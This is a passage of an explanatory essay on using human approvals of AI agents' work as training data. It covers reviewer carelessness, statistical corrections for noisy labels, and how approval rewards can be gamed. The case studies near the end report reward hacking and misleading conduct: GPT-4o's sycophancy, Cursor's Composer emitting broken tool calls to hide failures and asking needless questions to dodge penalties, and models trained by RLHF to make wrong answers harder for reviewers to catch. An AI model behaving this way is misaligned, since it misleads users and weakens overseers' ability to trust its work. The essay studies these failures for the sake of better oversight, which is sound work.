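Overall accuracy was about the same with forcing (57%) as without it (56%). Since a quarter of the advice was wrong, these averages imply that accuracy on questions with good advice fell from about 72% to 67%. Forcing seems to have made people more sceptical of advice in general. For approvals, that would mean users catch more bad items but also wrongly reject more good ones, which is still worthwhile if approving a bad item does much more harm than rejecting a good one.

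Participants rated the forced versions about 0.3 points more complex on a five-point scale. The improvement on wrong advice was clear only among people who enjoy demanding thought, but the study may have been too small to detect a weaker effect in everyone else.

Later tests are less encouraging. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), 214 people reviewed AI plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. Some took a short quiz on the assumptions behind the plan, some considered what would happen if a key step changed, some did both, and some got no questions. People who took the quiz accepted fewer faulty drafts than those who considered changes, but neither group differed reliably from people who got no questions.

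The paper's analyses also conflict. Its simple comparison gives the quiz group the highest accuracy, but a model that adjusts for differences between people and tasks puts that group's odds of accurate feedback at 0.45 times those of the group asked no questions. The paper describes the two results as consistent, so one of them may contain a coding error. Until someone resolves this, the experiment is weak evidence for the quiz. *AI Watchdog* also cites a study of 373 people in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI recommendations about psychiatric patients' risk of violence.

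The question an approval request asks probably matters a lot. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants often ran checks that couldn't expose the fault, and they were about as confident on tasks where they caught few faults as on tasks where they caught many. Asking "Did you test this?" would therefore get an honest yes that doesn't show whether the test could have exposed the fault. For the billing code that ignored refunds, a better request would be "Enter the total for a customer with one refund", because the reviewer would have to produce the relevant evidence. This works best for known kinds of fault, though, because someone has to know in advance that refunds are a risk.

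The answers also measure care. Suppose a prompt asks which folder a command will delete and offers k options. If everyone who looks answers correctly and everyone else guesses at random, and a share a of answers are correct, then the share who looked is

(a − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k).

If the question has four options and 70% of answers are correct, about 60% of people looked. An approval with a wrong answer is then certainly reflexive, and an approval with a right answer has an 86% chance (0.60/0.70) of coming from someone who looked. The answers are more direct evidence than review time, but they cover only the part of the request that the question is about. Someone can correctly name the folder without noticing that the command also uploads it.

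Asking reviewers to choose between two versions can measure whether they recognise a fault. The company shows the agent's change beside a copy with a known fault, in random order, and asks which one to merge. This removes the bias towards approving. In the simple signal detection model, a reviewer with a d′ of 1 who rejects only very suspicious items (a threshold of 2) would catch 16% of faulty changes shown alone, but would pick the sound version 76% of the time when shown both. The 76% shouldn't replace the catch rate for ordinary approvals, because reviewers making the comparison know there is a fault. Their preference also doesn't show that the real change is good, since it may contain a fault of its own.

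Such questions will annoy people if they appear on every command. Answering a 15-second question on each of 50 prompts takes more than 12 minutes, and users who find that intolerable will switch the prompts off or have another AI answer for them. A company could ask them on a random tenth of routine requests and on every request that could do serious damage.

### Changing how teams review

Companies can also change who reviews what, and how much. The likely costs differ, as do the ways around each measure:

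| Measure | Delay | Annoyance | Likely workaround |
|---|---|---|---|
| A limit on reviews per person | Work waits in the queue | Authors chase reviewers | Merging without review |
| Reviewer rotation | New reviewers have to learn the code | People lose work they know well | Asking the previous reviewer what to do |
| Audits of long approval streaks | A second person repeats the work | Careful reviewers feel accused | Rejecting something harmless to end the streak |
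| A minimum time per item | Clear items take as long as doubtful ones | Waiting after the decision is made | Opening the item and doing something else |
| A written rationale from the author | Authors prepare more | Small changes need paperwork | Having an AI write it |

Some reviewers have already adopted measures like the last one. In a survey reported in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 62.5% of respondents described checking AI-written pull requests more deeply, for example by running the code themselves. 59.5% wanted certain conditions met before they would review, such as a human owner, a rationale or a statement of what AI had written. Some also refused to review broad AI-generated changes in one pass. The survey did not test whether these practices help reviewers catch more faults.

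A minimum time before users can approve has some experimental support from the 30-second wait in Buçinca and colleagues' study. But their participants waited before seeing the advice, so they could form their own answer. There is less reason to expect a greyed-out "approve" button to work, because the user can already see the finished answer.

Whether rotating reviewers to different work helps depends on why checking has declined. It might help reviewers who have grown used to one kind of request. It wouldn't help those who trust the agent too much, because they would still trust it after the move, and even careful reviewers could miss more errors in unfamiliar code. A company could test rotation by assigning half its reviewers to it at random and planting errors for both groups. Detecting a rise in the share of errors caught from 30% to 50% would take about 90 planted errors per group.

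*Habituation at the Gate* proposes streak audits, which take a lot of work if the auditor rereads real items. If 5% of the items in a streak are bad, a sample of five has only about a 23% chance of including one, and an 80% chance takes about 32 items. Planting a few errors in the next items the reviewer sees takes less work. A reviewer who catches 90% of errors has a one in a thousand chance of missing three in a row, while one who catches 13.6% has a 65% chance. If the timing is unpredictable, planting errors also keeps reviewers from avoiding an audit by rejecting something harmless to end the streak.

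Another proposal is to set time budgets based on how much reviewers can read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) criticises governance frameworks for listing what human overseers must do, with little on whether they realistically can do it at each decision point. As a rough check, a code reviewer who spends one second on each line can read 3,600 lines in an hour, or nine pull requests of 400 lines. If the reviewer gets twenty of these a day and has one hour for them, at least eleven can't get a full reading. The company can provide more review time, reduce the number of changes, or choose which ones to merge without human review and label them as such in the record.

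## Correcting and weighting approvals before training

Better requests only improve future approvals. A company still has to decide how much each approval it has already collected should count in training. The methods for doing this differ mainly in what the company must know about its reviewers, from rough review times to separate error rates for each person.

In a hypothetical log of 10,000 items, 10% are bad, and reviewers catch them at the invented rates used earlier for three working speeds. The assumptions are that reviewers never reject a good item and that bad items are equally common at every speed.

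| Pace per item | Catch rate | Items | Approved | Bad items among those approved | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 2 seconds | 5% | 7,000 | 6,965 | 665 (9.5%) | 35 |
| 2 to 15 seconds | 30% | 2,000 | 1,940 | 140 (7.2%) | 60 |
| Over 15 seconds | 80% | 1,000 | 920 | 20 (2.2%) | 80 |
| All | | 10,000 | 9,825 | 825 (8.4%) | 175 |

### Discarding the fastest approvals

The simplest method needs only review times and a threshold. If the company keeps only approvals from the slowest group, the share that are bad falls from 8.4% to 2.2%, but it discards 91% of all approvals.

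Whether to discard fast approvals depends on what the company is training. A model that learns by imitating approved work would lose 8,100 good examples to avoid 805 bad ones. The loss would be much smaller for a model that learns to tell good items from bad, because fast approvals hardly distinguish the two.

The threshold should also apply to rejections, at least if the model is meant to learn how common faults are. If the company keeps all 175 rejections alongside the 920 slow approvals, 16% of its examples are rejections, although only 10% of items are bad.

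Before filtering out fast approvals, the company should also be fairly sure that they are careless, because the response-time methods in Sawarni et al. and Kaufmann et al. treat fast choices as signs of strong preference.

### Replacing approvals with probabilities

A company that knows the catch rate at each pace doesn't have to discard anything. It can label each approval with the probability that the item is good, which here is 90.5%, 92.8% or 97.8%. These are called soft labels. If q is the label and p is the model's prediction, the usual loss is

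−q log p − (1 − q) log(1 − p),

which is lowest on average when the predictions match the labels.

Teams can easily get soft labels wrong by confusing weak evidence of quality with evidence of a fault. Without any review, an item has a 90% chance of being good, and a fast approval raises that to only 90.5%, so it adds almost no information. A team that used the 5% catch rate as the label would train the model to treat 95% of what users click through as bad.

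Soft labels also pull every kind of item towards the average. Suppose half of all database deletions are bad. Fast reviewers would reject 2.5% of all deletions, and the rest would get the standard label of 9.5% bad. The average label would then be about 12% bad, far below the true 50%. With the slowest reviewers it would be 41%. Different kinds of item keep their ranking, but the differences between them shrink. To fix this, the company has to replace the overall 10% with an estimate for each kind of item, and the only evidence for that in the log is how often reviewers reject that kind.

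### Correcting the loss for known error rates

A different approach leaves the labels alone and changes the loss, so that the reviewers' mistakes cancel out on average. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues worked out how to do this in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, published in 2013. Let G be the loss if we label an item good and B the loss if we label it bad. With catch rate c and false-rejection rate f, the corrected losses are

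for an approval: (cG − fB)/(c − f)

for a rejection: ((1 − f)B − (1 − c)G)/(c − f).

With the 13.6% catch rate from Anthropic's experiment and a false-rejection rate of 1%, c − f is 0.126. An approval then counts as 1.08G − 0.08B, and a rejection as 7.86B − 6.86G. The rejection gets such a large weight because it has to stand in for all the bad items that reviewers missed. It also has to cancel the "good" labels those items received. For a bad item, the average is

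0.864 × (1.08G − 0.08B) + 0.136 × (7.86B − 6.86G) = B,

which is the loss a perfect label would have given.

The correction adds noise. In Natarajan and colleagues' guarantee, the error from having limited data is proportional to 1/(c − f) and shrinks with the square root of the number of labels. With c − f at 0.126, matching the guarantee for perfect labels therefore takes 1/0.126², or about 63 times as many labels. This is an upper bound. Estimating only a 10% bad-item rate would take about 15 times as many labels as it would with perfect ones. The bound falls quickly as reviewing improves, to about 12 times at a catch rate of 30% and 1.6 times at 80%.

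The correction also requires accurate error rates. *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) calls this requirement the bottleneck of such methods, since earlier work either assumed the rates or needed clean or repeated labels to estimate them. Small errors in f, the rate at which reviewers wrongly reject good items, matter most. If f is 1% and the company assumes it is zero, the company would estimate a 10% bad-item rate as 16.6%.

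*Learning in the Presence of Corruption* (2015) points out that the corrected loss can be negative even when the original never is. With the logarithmic loss above, it has no lower limit for a single rejected item, because G grows without bound as the predicted probability that the item is bad approaches 1. A large network that can memorise individual items could keep lowering its loss by pushing this probability closer to 1 for rejected items, without learning anything useful about the rest. To prevent this, the company would have to limit the loss or stop training early.

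Natarajan and colleagues also offer a simpler version that avoids negative terms. It weights approvals and rejections differently, and at these error rates a rejection counts about 13 times as much as an approval. This is enough to decide whether an item is more likely bad than good, but it doesn't give an accurate probability. They tuned the weights by cross-validation instead of assuming they knew the error rates.

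### Treating rejections as labels and approvals as unlabelled

If users seldom reject anything without a reason, a company can trust the rejections and treat every approval as unlabelled. Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, studied the reverse problem, where the trusted labels are positive. They had a list of proteins known to belong to a certain category and a much larger database of proteins that might or might not belong.

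With the classes reversed, their method first trains a model to predict rejections, then divides by the catch rate:

chance that an item is bad = predicted chance of rejection / c.

If the model predicts that users reject 2% of items like this one and the catch rate is 13.6%, about 14.7 of every 100 such items are bad. Users reject 2 of the bad items, leaving 12.7 among the 98 approved, or 13%. Elkan and Noto then enter each unlabelled item into the training data twice. Here, an approved item would appear once as "bad" with a weight of 0.13 and once as "good" with a weight of 0.87. Unlike soft labels based on pace alone, these weights vary with the item.

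A company that only wants to rank items, for example to choose which approvals to recheck first, can skip the division, because dividing every prediction by the same number doesn't change the order.

The method makes two strong assumptions. One is that reviewers never reject a good item. If they reject 1% of good items, a predicted rejection rate of 2% implies that about 8% of items are bad, not 15%. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (2013) notes that learning from noisy labels reduces to this problem when only one class has wrong labels. Correcting the loss is therefore safer when f isn't close to zero, provided the company knows f.

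The other assumption is that every bad item has the same chance of rejection. Catch rates were 75% and 8% on two of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks. At those rates, a predicted rejection rate of 2% could mean that 3% of items are bad or that 25% are. The method would therefore give the biggest underestimates for the faults that reviewers are worst at finding. *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration* explains that existing methods for handling unequal chances either need each item's chance of being labelled or rely on very restrictive assumptions.

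Planted errors are a better source for estimating the catch rate than the log itself. Elkan and Noto estimate it from the log by averaging the model's predictions over the labelled items, and in a simulation with 20 such items they got 0.193 when the true rate was 0.2. *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting* (Liu and Tao, 2014) similarly estimates error rates from the most extreme predictions. Both methods depend on some items being almost certainly bad, judging by their features. If rejected items look only 50% likely to be bad, Elkan and Noto's average comes out at half the true catch rate.

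A recent test on language models supports treating unlabelled items as unlabelled. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, simulated users who copied some of the answers they liked and none that they disliked. (Here the trustworthy labels are the positive ones.) They then trained reward models, which score answers, and measured how much of the variation in the true ratings each model explained:

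| Training method | Variation explained, UltraFeedback dataset |
|---|---|
| Treat every uncopied answer as disliked | 15% |
| Weight by the chance of copying, but still treat uncopied answers as disliked | 15% |
| Treat uncopied answers as unlabelled | 47% |
| ImplicitRM, the paper's method, which does both | 52% |

The second and third rows each show one of several methods the researchers tried. ImplicitRM's advantage over the first method was largest when users copied only 10% of the answers they liked, which corresponds to a low catch rate. The simulation didn't include users who copied an answer by accident, so it had no equivalent of a false rejection.

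### Weighting reviewers

If the company knows each reviewer's error rates, it can use that person's own c and f in any of these methods and give more weight to better reviewers. Suppose two reviewers each wrongly reject 1% of good items, but the first catches 80% of bad items and the second catches 5%. If 10% of items are bad, one decision by the first reviewer is as useful for estimating that rate as about 66 decisions by the second. If the second reviewer caught 30% of bad items instead, it would be as useful as between three and four of their decisions.

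Each reviewer's approvals should be weighted by how well that reviewer catches deliberately planted errors, not by how often they agree with other reviewers. The Dawid–Skene method estimates reliability from agreement, so it can rank the only careful reviewer last when the others miss the same errors.

With heavy weighting, the model may learn one person's taste. If a single careful reviewer supplies most of the effective data, the model will learn that reviewer's preferred library along with their skill at spotting faults. Capping each person's total weight limits this but makes training somewhat noisier.

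### Preference training that tolerates wrong labels

Developers often train language models on pairs of answers instead of single items. A popular method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred answer in each pair more likely relative to the other. If people label a share ε of pairs the wrong way round, Natarajan and colleagues' correction becomes

((1 − ε) × loss as labelled − ε × loss with the label reversed)/(1 − 2ε).

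*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) calls this robust DPO and points out that the divisor reaches zero at ε = 50%, where the labels are pure noise.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) tested it by deliberately flipping labels in about 20,000 comparisons and training a small model on the altered data. The table shows how often a separate scoring model rated the small model's answers higher than those of a model trained by ordinary DPO on the unflipped labels, so 50% means the two models' answers were equally good.

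| Method | 10% flipped | 20% flipped | 30% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 45.9% | 41.7% | 34.5% |
| Label smoothing, given the true flip rate | 43.9% | 36.6% | 29.9% |
| Robust DPO, given the true flip rate | 49.4% | 46.6% | 40.0% |
| A separate weight for each comparison | 53.4% | 53.7% | 55.1% |

Even with the exact flip rate, the correction recovered only part of the loss. Label smoothing, which makes every label slightly less certain, did worse than no correction. The last method, from Luo and colleagues, reduces the weight of comparisons that the trained model strongly disagrees with. It also scored 52.8% with no flipped labels, so undoing the flips doesn't explain all of its advantage.

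Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, found that the benefit of correcting for flipped labels depends on what the company trains. On two small models, with up to 40% of labels flipped, robust DPO raised the average win rate over the starting model from 71% to 85% and from 66% to 75%. The same correction hardly helped reward models, whose scores rose from 75.5% to 75.7% and from 63.9% to 65.9%. The paper's new loss did better in both settings and still works in theory if the company overestimates the flip rate. That would help anyone with only a rough estimate, although the proof assumes that one answer in each pair is always truly better.

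Robust methods can also reduce performance when labels are fairly clean. The variant in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) generally did worse than competing methods at low noise and caught up as noise increased.

These methods will probably work less well on approvals than on the flipped labels in the tests, for two reasons. First, a pair made from an approved item and a rejected one is seldom reversed but often a tie, with both items good or both bad. With 10% bad items, a catch rate of 13.6% and a false-rejection rate of 1%, about 9% of approved items are bad and 40% of rejected items are good. If the company pairs them at random, 3.5% of pairs are reversed and 42% are ties. A correction for flipped labels doesn't address ties, so it would be better to remove doubtful rejections before making the pairs.

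The second reason is that reviewers' mistakes follow patterns. A method that looks for labels that conflict with the model's predictions can't find a fault that nearly everyone approves, because the model learns to predict approval. In Luo and colleagues' simulations, their method cut estimation error compared with ordinary DPO by 40% when labels were flipped at random, and by 21% when flips depended on a feature of the item. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead lets the chance of a flip vary with the item. This seems better suited to approvals, since review pace could be one of the predictors, but Luo and colleagues note that the approach is reliable only if its model of the flips is correct.

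### When care depends on the item

Approvals are harder to correct and weight because reviewers don't choose at random which items to review carefully. They slow down for items that look risky or unfamiliar, so a company that keeps only careful approvals also changes which items its model learns from.

Suppose an agent makes 9,000 routine requests, 2% of them bad, and 1,000 risky ones, 30% of them bad. Reviewers look carefully at 5% of the routine requests and 60% of the risky ones, and careful reviewers are always right:

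| | Routine | Risky | Bad share overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All requests | 9,000 | 1,000 | 4.8% |
| Carefully reviewed | 450 | 600 | 18% |
| Careful approvals | 441 | 420 | 0% |

Every careful approval in this example is correct, but the training data are still badly skewed toward risky requests. These make up 49% of the careful approvals but only 7% of all good requests. An agent that learned by imitating those approvals could delete files far more often than its users wanted. The skew does less harm to a model that only judges requests and can tell risky ones from the rest, because the share of bad requests in each group hasn't changed.

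The usual remedy is inverse-probability weighting, which weights each carefully reviewed request by one divided by its chance of careful review. A routine request then counts 20 times and a risky one 1.67 times, so the 450 routine requests stand for 9,000 and the 600 risky ones for 1,000. This restores the original mix and the 4.8%.

Uneven weights make the data less informative. A standard measure of this is the effective sample size, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here, the 1,050 careful reviews carry about as much information as 550 reviews from a random sample.

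The weights only correct for differences that the company has recorded. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026), for example, measured a property of language models' reasoning only on questions they had answered correctly, then used weights based on the number of steps in each question to estimate the figure for all questions. The true figure was 50.7%. Weighting gave 56.4% or 55.5%, depending on how the researchers calculated the chances of a correct answer, removing only 23% or 34% of the error.

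Weighting works even less well when selection depends on quality itself. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, simulated thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings for a system whose answers were good 62.5% of the time. They varied how much more likely dissatisfied users were to respond:

| Dissatisfied users respond up to | Error of the plain average | Error after weighting by topic |
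|---|---|---|
| As often as satisfied ones | 2.5 points | 0.2 points |
| 3 times as often | 18 points | 12 points |
| 10 times as often | 36 points | 25 points |
| 30 times as often | 43 points | 31 points |

The log doesn't contain enough information to determine the quality of the answers. For each topic, it shows only how many people responded and how many of them were positive, but there are three unknowns: the quality of the answers and the response rates of satisfied and dissatisfied users. Adding rough estimates of the response rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points. But those estimates were close to the values the researchers had used in the simulation, so a real company might see larger errors.

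Reviewers create the same problem when they slow down because they have noticed something odd. As with planted errors, measuring their pace on the preceding items avoids some of this.

Weighting fails for items that nobody reviews carefully. If reviewers always click through requests to run a test script, even a large log contains no careful decisions about such requests to weight. Weighting works almost as badly when careful reviews are very rare, because a reviewed item that had a 0.1% chance of careful review gets a weight of 1,000 and can dominate the result. Capping the weights makes the results steadier but brings back some of the skew.

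A model's predictions can reduce the noise. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) combines scarce human comparisons of chatbots with a language model's judgements, relying less on the model for pairs of chatbots where it is inaccurate. A company could have an automated check score every request, then use the weighted careful reviews to correct the check's errors. For items with no careful reviews, though, the company would rely entirely on the check.

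A better solution is to choose some items for careful review at random. If the company reviews a random 2% of every kind of item this way, no weight exceeds 50. The company also knows each item's chance of being reviewed from its own sampling rule, so it doesn't have to estimate that chance from reviewers' habits.

### Choosing a method and testing it

The only convincing test uses carefully reviewed items that played no part in training or in setting the error rates. These items should be a random sample of all items, including rejected ones. Agreement with the original log is a useless measure. In the opening example, a model that approves everything agrees with 98% of the log but catches no errors. *Recovering True Classifier Performance in Positive-Unlabeled Learning* shows that standard performance measures are biased when unlabelled items are used in place of items whose class is known,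 and that correcting the measures requires knowing the true share of each class.

The test set has to contain enough bad items. If 10% of items are bad, a random sample of 500 has about 50 bad ones, and a model that catches 40 of them could have a true catch rate anywhere from 67% to 89%. Comparisons between two methods should therefore use the same test items, with thresholds set so that both methods reject the same share of good ones. It also helps to include two simple baselines, a model trained on the raw approvals and one trained only on careful reviews. If a correction doesn't beat both, the company should use the better baseline.

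| What the company has | Method to try | What to check on the held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| Review times only | Discard approvals too fast for any reading | Fast approvals are bad more often than the ones it kept |
| A catch rate for each pace | Soft labels | About 90.5% of items with a 90.5% label are good |
| Reliable overall values of c and f, and a very large log | Corrected loss | Results barely change when c and f move within their margins of error |
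| A catch rate, and almost no false rejections | Rejections as labels, approvals as unlabelled | Items with a predicted 15% chance of being bad are bad about 15% of the time, for each kind of fault |
| Error rates for each reviewer | Reviewer weights | The weighted version beats equal weights |
| Pairs of answers with some labels reversed | Robust preference training | It beats ordinary DPO at the company's own noise level |
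| A known chance of careful review for every item | Inverse-probability weights, combined with any of the others | The weighted data have the same mix of items as the full log |

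## What models learn when approval is the reward

Methods for filtering, weighting and correcting approvals mostly treat reviewers' error rates as fixed. But training a model on approvals changes its outputs, and reviewers may then catch a different share of its faults.

If reviewers never reject a good item, the only items they reject are the bad ones they catch, which make up a share bc of the total. So

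approval rate = 1 − bc,

where b is the bad-item rate and c is the catch rate. Training can raise the approval rate by lowering b, which means making fewer errors, or by lowering c, which means making errors harder to catch. If 5% of items are bad and reviewers catch 13.6% of those, the approval rate is 99.3%. Removing every error would raise it to 100%, and so would hiding every error. Both changes add the same 0.7 percentage points.

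Cutting b or c by a tenth has the same effect, since the formula multiplies them. Which one falls depends on what is easier for the model to learn. Fixing the error may well be easier on tasks the model can nearly do, but it may not be on hard tasks. Suppose an honest attempt fails half the time and reviewers catch 80% of the failures, so they approve 60% of attempts. Another approach always fails, but its results look so plausible that reviewers catch only 10% of them and approve 90%. Training on approvals would favour the second approach.

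The catch rate, c, can also fall without the agent disguising its faults. Suppose an agent's bad items are split equally between two kinds, and reviewers catch 75% of one kind and 8% of the other, the rates for two of Dissanayake and colleagues' tasks. If training removes all the items of the first kind, b halves, which is a real improvement. But c falls from about 42% to 8%, so further approvals do little to remove the remaining faults.

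If reviewers also reject 1% of good items, those rejections make up 0.95% of all items, while the bad items they catch make up 0.68%. More than half of the possible gain in approval then comes from making good work more appealing. This is often harmless, but it also rewards a model for catering to reviewers' tastes.

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the standard way of training on people's judgements, can turn small biases in what reviewers like into strong habits in a model. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses this for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) summarises that paper as showing that the direction of the drift depends on the covariance between endorsing the user's view and the learned reward, measured across the starting model's answers. To a first approximation, the model becomes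 more agreeable if agreeable answers score higher on average.

Even a small reward for agreement can make a model much more likely to agree. Training usually balances reward against staying close to the starting model. In a simple case where the reward depends only on whether an answer agrees with the user, the best balance multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βΔ). Here Δ is the difference in average reward between agreeing and disagreeing answers, and β measures how strongly training favors reward over staying close to the starting model. Suppose a model agrees with users 40% of the time before training, and agreement raises the average reward by only 0.02. After training, the model agrees 64% of the time if β is 50, and 97% if β is 200.

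### How rising approval weakens the next round

In this simple model, a good item always earns approval and a bad one earns it with probability 1 − c, so avoiding an error raises the average reward by c. If c falls from 13.6% to 5%, that gain shrinks by nearly two-thirds, and a company needs about 2.7 times as many approvals to detect the same difference in quality between two versions.

This can create a loop. Training removes the faults that users notice, so users see fewer problems and check less, and the next round of training penalises the remaining faults more weakly. The approval rate keeps rising even if quality doesn't. If the fault rate b stays at 5% while the share of faults users catch, c, falls from 13.6% to 5%, approval rises from 99.3% to 99.75%. That looks like progress and gives users another reason to check less.

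Correcting for carelessness doesn't stop the loop if the company uses an old catch rate. In this example, reviewers would reject 0.25% of items. Dividing that by the old catch rate of 13.6% gives a bad-item rate of 1.8%, so the company would conclude that errors had fallen by almost two-thirds when they hadn't fallen at all.

Each step in the loop is plausible, but the evidence that people check less with experience is weaker than it first looks. An obvious failure could also make users start checking again. None of the companies discussed below has published catch rates for successive versions of its model, so their results can't show whether the whole loop occurs in practice.

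### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, including a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

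A modest change in reward weights can be enough to push a model toward flattery. As an invented example, suppose the total reward is (1 − w) times the primary score plus w times the user score, and that flattery lowers the primary score by 0.2 and raises the user score by 0.4. Flattery then changes the total by 0.6w − 0.2, so training discourages it when w is below a third and encourages it when w is above a third.

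Before the launch, OpenAI's standard evaluations looked good, and so did its A/B tests, which give different versions to randomly chosen users and compare the results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that users preferred the new version's responses and were more likely to return to it daily. But the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone said the new version felt off. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, and it decided to launch based on the user results.

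The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began returning users to the previous version, from March. That version also had problems. Hill and Valentino-DeVries note that chief executive Sam Altman described the last couple of updates as too sycophantic.

The A/B test was a poor check on the thumbs-up reward because both depended on whether users liked the answers at the time. If people enjoy flattery, a more flattering model does better on both. The testers' unease was more independent evidence, but harder to weigh against a favourable number. OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

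Careless approval probably played only a small part. Someone who gives a flattering answer a thumbs-up has usually read it. They were rating how much they liked the answer, and OpenAI's training treated that rating as evidence that the answer was good. How much the thumbs data contributed is less certain. OpenAI initially said that several changes may have contributed, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams blamed giving too much weight to exchanges users liked.

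### Two rewards at Cursor

The simple version of the reward for Tab, Cursor's code-suggestion model, is 0.75 for an accepted suggestion, −0.25 for a rejected one and 0 for showing nothing. Jackson and colleagues report that the trained model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor and that developers accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

If developers gave both models the same number of opportunities, the total number of accepted suggestions hardly changed, because 0.79 × 1.28 is about 1.01. If the old acceptance rate was 30%, developers accepted 30 of every 100 suggestions the old model made and rejected 70. The new model would make 79 suggestions, of which developers would accept about 30 and reject 49. The total reward would roughly double, from 5 to 10.6, almost entirely because the new model made fewer suggestions.

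That result is useful because unwanted suggestions are distracting and Cursor set out to reduce them. But it isn't evidence that the accepted code got better, because a fault that developers don't notice doesn't lower the model's reward.

Cursor's reward for its coding model Composer depends on what users do later, such as whether they keep its edits, so code that only looks right is less likely to earn it. Cursor's account of the training describes two ways Composer still learned to score well without doing better work.

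The first involved tool calls, the commands a model uses to read files or run programs. Cursor originally discarded any example with an invalid tool call. Composer learned to emit a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which kept the failures out of the data. If a model succeeds at 60% of tasks and earns 1 for each success and −1 for each failure, its average reward is 0.2. If every failure were left out of the data, its average would be 1, even though it hadn't solved any more tasks. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as negative examples.

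In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because part of its reward came from the edits it made and it couldn't be penalised for code it didn't write. Tab's reward also favours holding back, since making no suggestion earns zero, which is better than making one that developers will probably reject. Cursor intended this for Tab, but Composer's users had asked it to do the work. Cursor noticed through monitoring that Composer was making fewer edits, and changed the reward.

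The first problem came from a rule about which examples to keep, and the second from too little penalty for avoiding work, so more careful users would not have prevented either.

### Hearts and farewells

Meta has published an unusually detailed test of how much difference the weight on user approval makes. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which chatbot messages would receive a heart emoji, then used its predictions as part of the reward. Only about 0.1% of messages get a heart. The other parts of the reward, for helpfulness and safety, had weights of 0.7 and 0.3 throughout. The researchers then compared the three resulting chatbots on real users, with at least a million prompts each:

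| Weight on hearts | Change in heart rate | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People tend to leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. So the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes turn after turn to a user who hadn't finished talking. It also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

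The 28% gain is small in absolute terms, at about 28 extra hearts per 100,000 messages, compared with roughly 2,080 extra messages containing "bye". Some of those farewells were surely appropriate, but most of what training changed here was not directly connected to satisfied users giving hearts.

Before this training, the predictor's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual rate of hearts across ten earlier versions of the chatbot. But Meta hadn't trained those versions to get hearts. A measure can track approval very well across ordinary models and still reward the wrong behaviour when a model is trained to maximise it. The predictor was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals.

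The failures at the three companies have different causes:

| Failure | Flaw in the reward | Would closer reading by users have prevented it? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's flattery | Users liked it at the time, and other signals counted for too little | Perhaps partly |
| Composer's broken tool calls | Failed examples dropped out of the data | No |
| Composer's needless questions | Avoiding an edit carried too little penalty | No |
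| The Meta chatbot's farewells | Hearts tend to come at the end of a chat | No |

None of the four problems clearly came from careless approval, but this doesn't show that careless approval is harmless, because users and staff could see all four. If training had rewarded a subtle security hole that nobody checks for, users would have kept the edits and not complained, so these companies' user metrics would have looked fine.

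### When reviewers try and still miss the fault

In the best-known experiment on hidden faults, Wen, Zhong and colleagues trained small models on two tasks and had people judge the models' answers before and after training (*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, 2024). In one task, the model answered a question about a long passage and argued for its choice, and 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer. In the other, the model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to judge each program.

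For the reading task, the researchers tried two reward models, one trained on judgements of similar arguments and one on general chatbot preferences. For programming, they rewarded a program that passed the two easiest tests, because they had found that people mostly wrote a few simple tests themselves. Correctness barely improved in any of the three setups, but people approved more of the answers and caught fewer of the wrong ones:

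| Setup | Rise in approval, percentage points | Catch rate before | Catch rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 59.0% | 34.9% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 53.3% | 29.8% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 70.4% | 52.1% |

Reviewers put in at least as much effort after training as before. They used the full three minutes on the reading task both times, and they spent slightly longer on the programs (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests. The wrong programs became harder to read and better at passing simple tests. A company that tracked only review time would have missed the drop in the catch rate.

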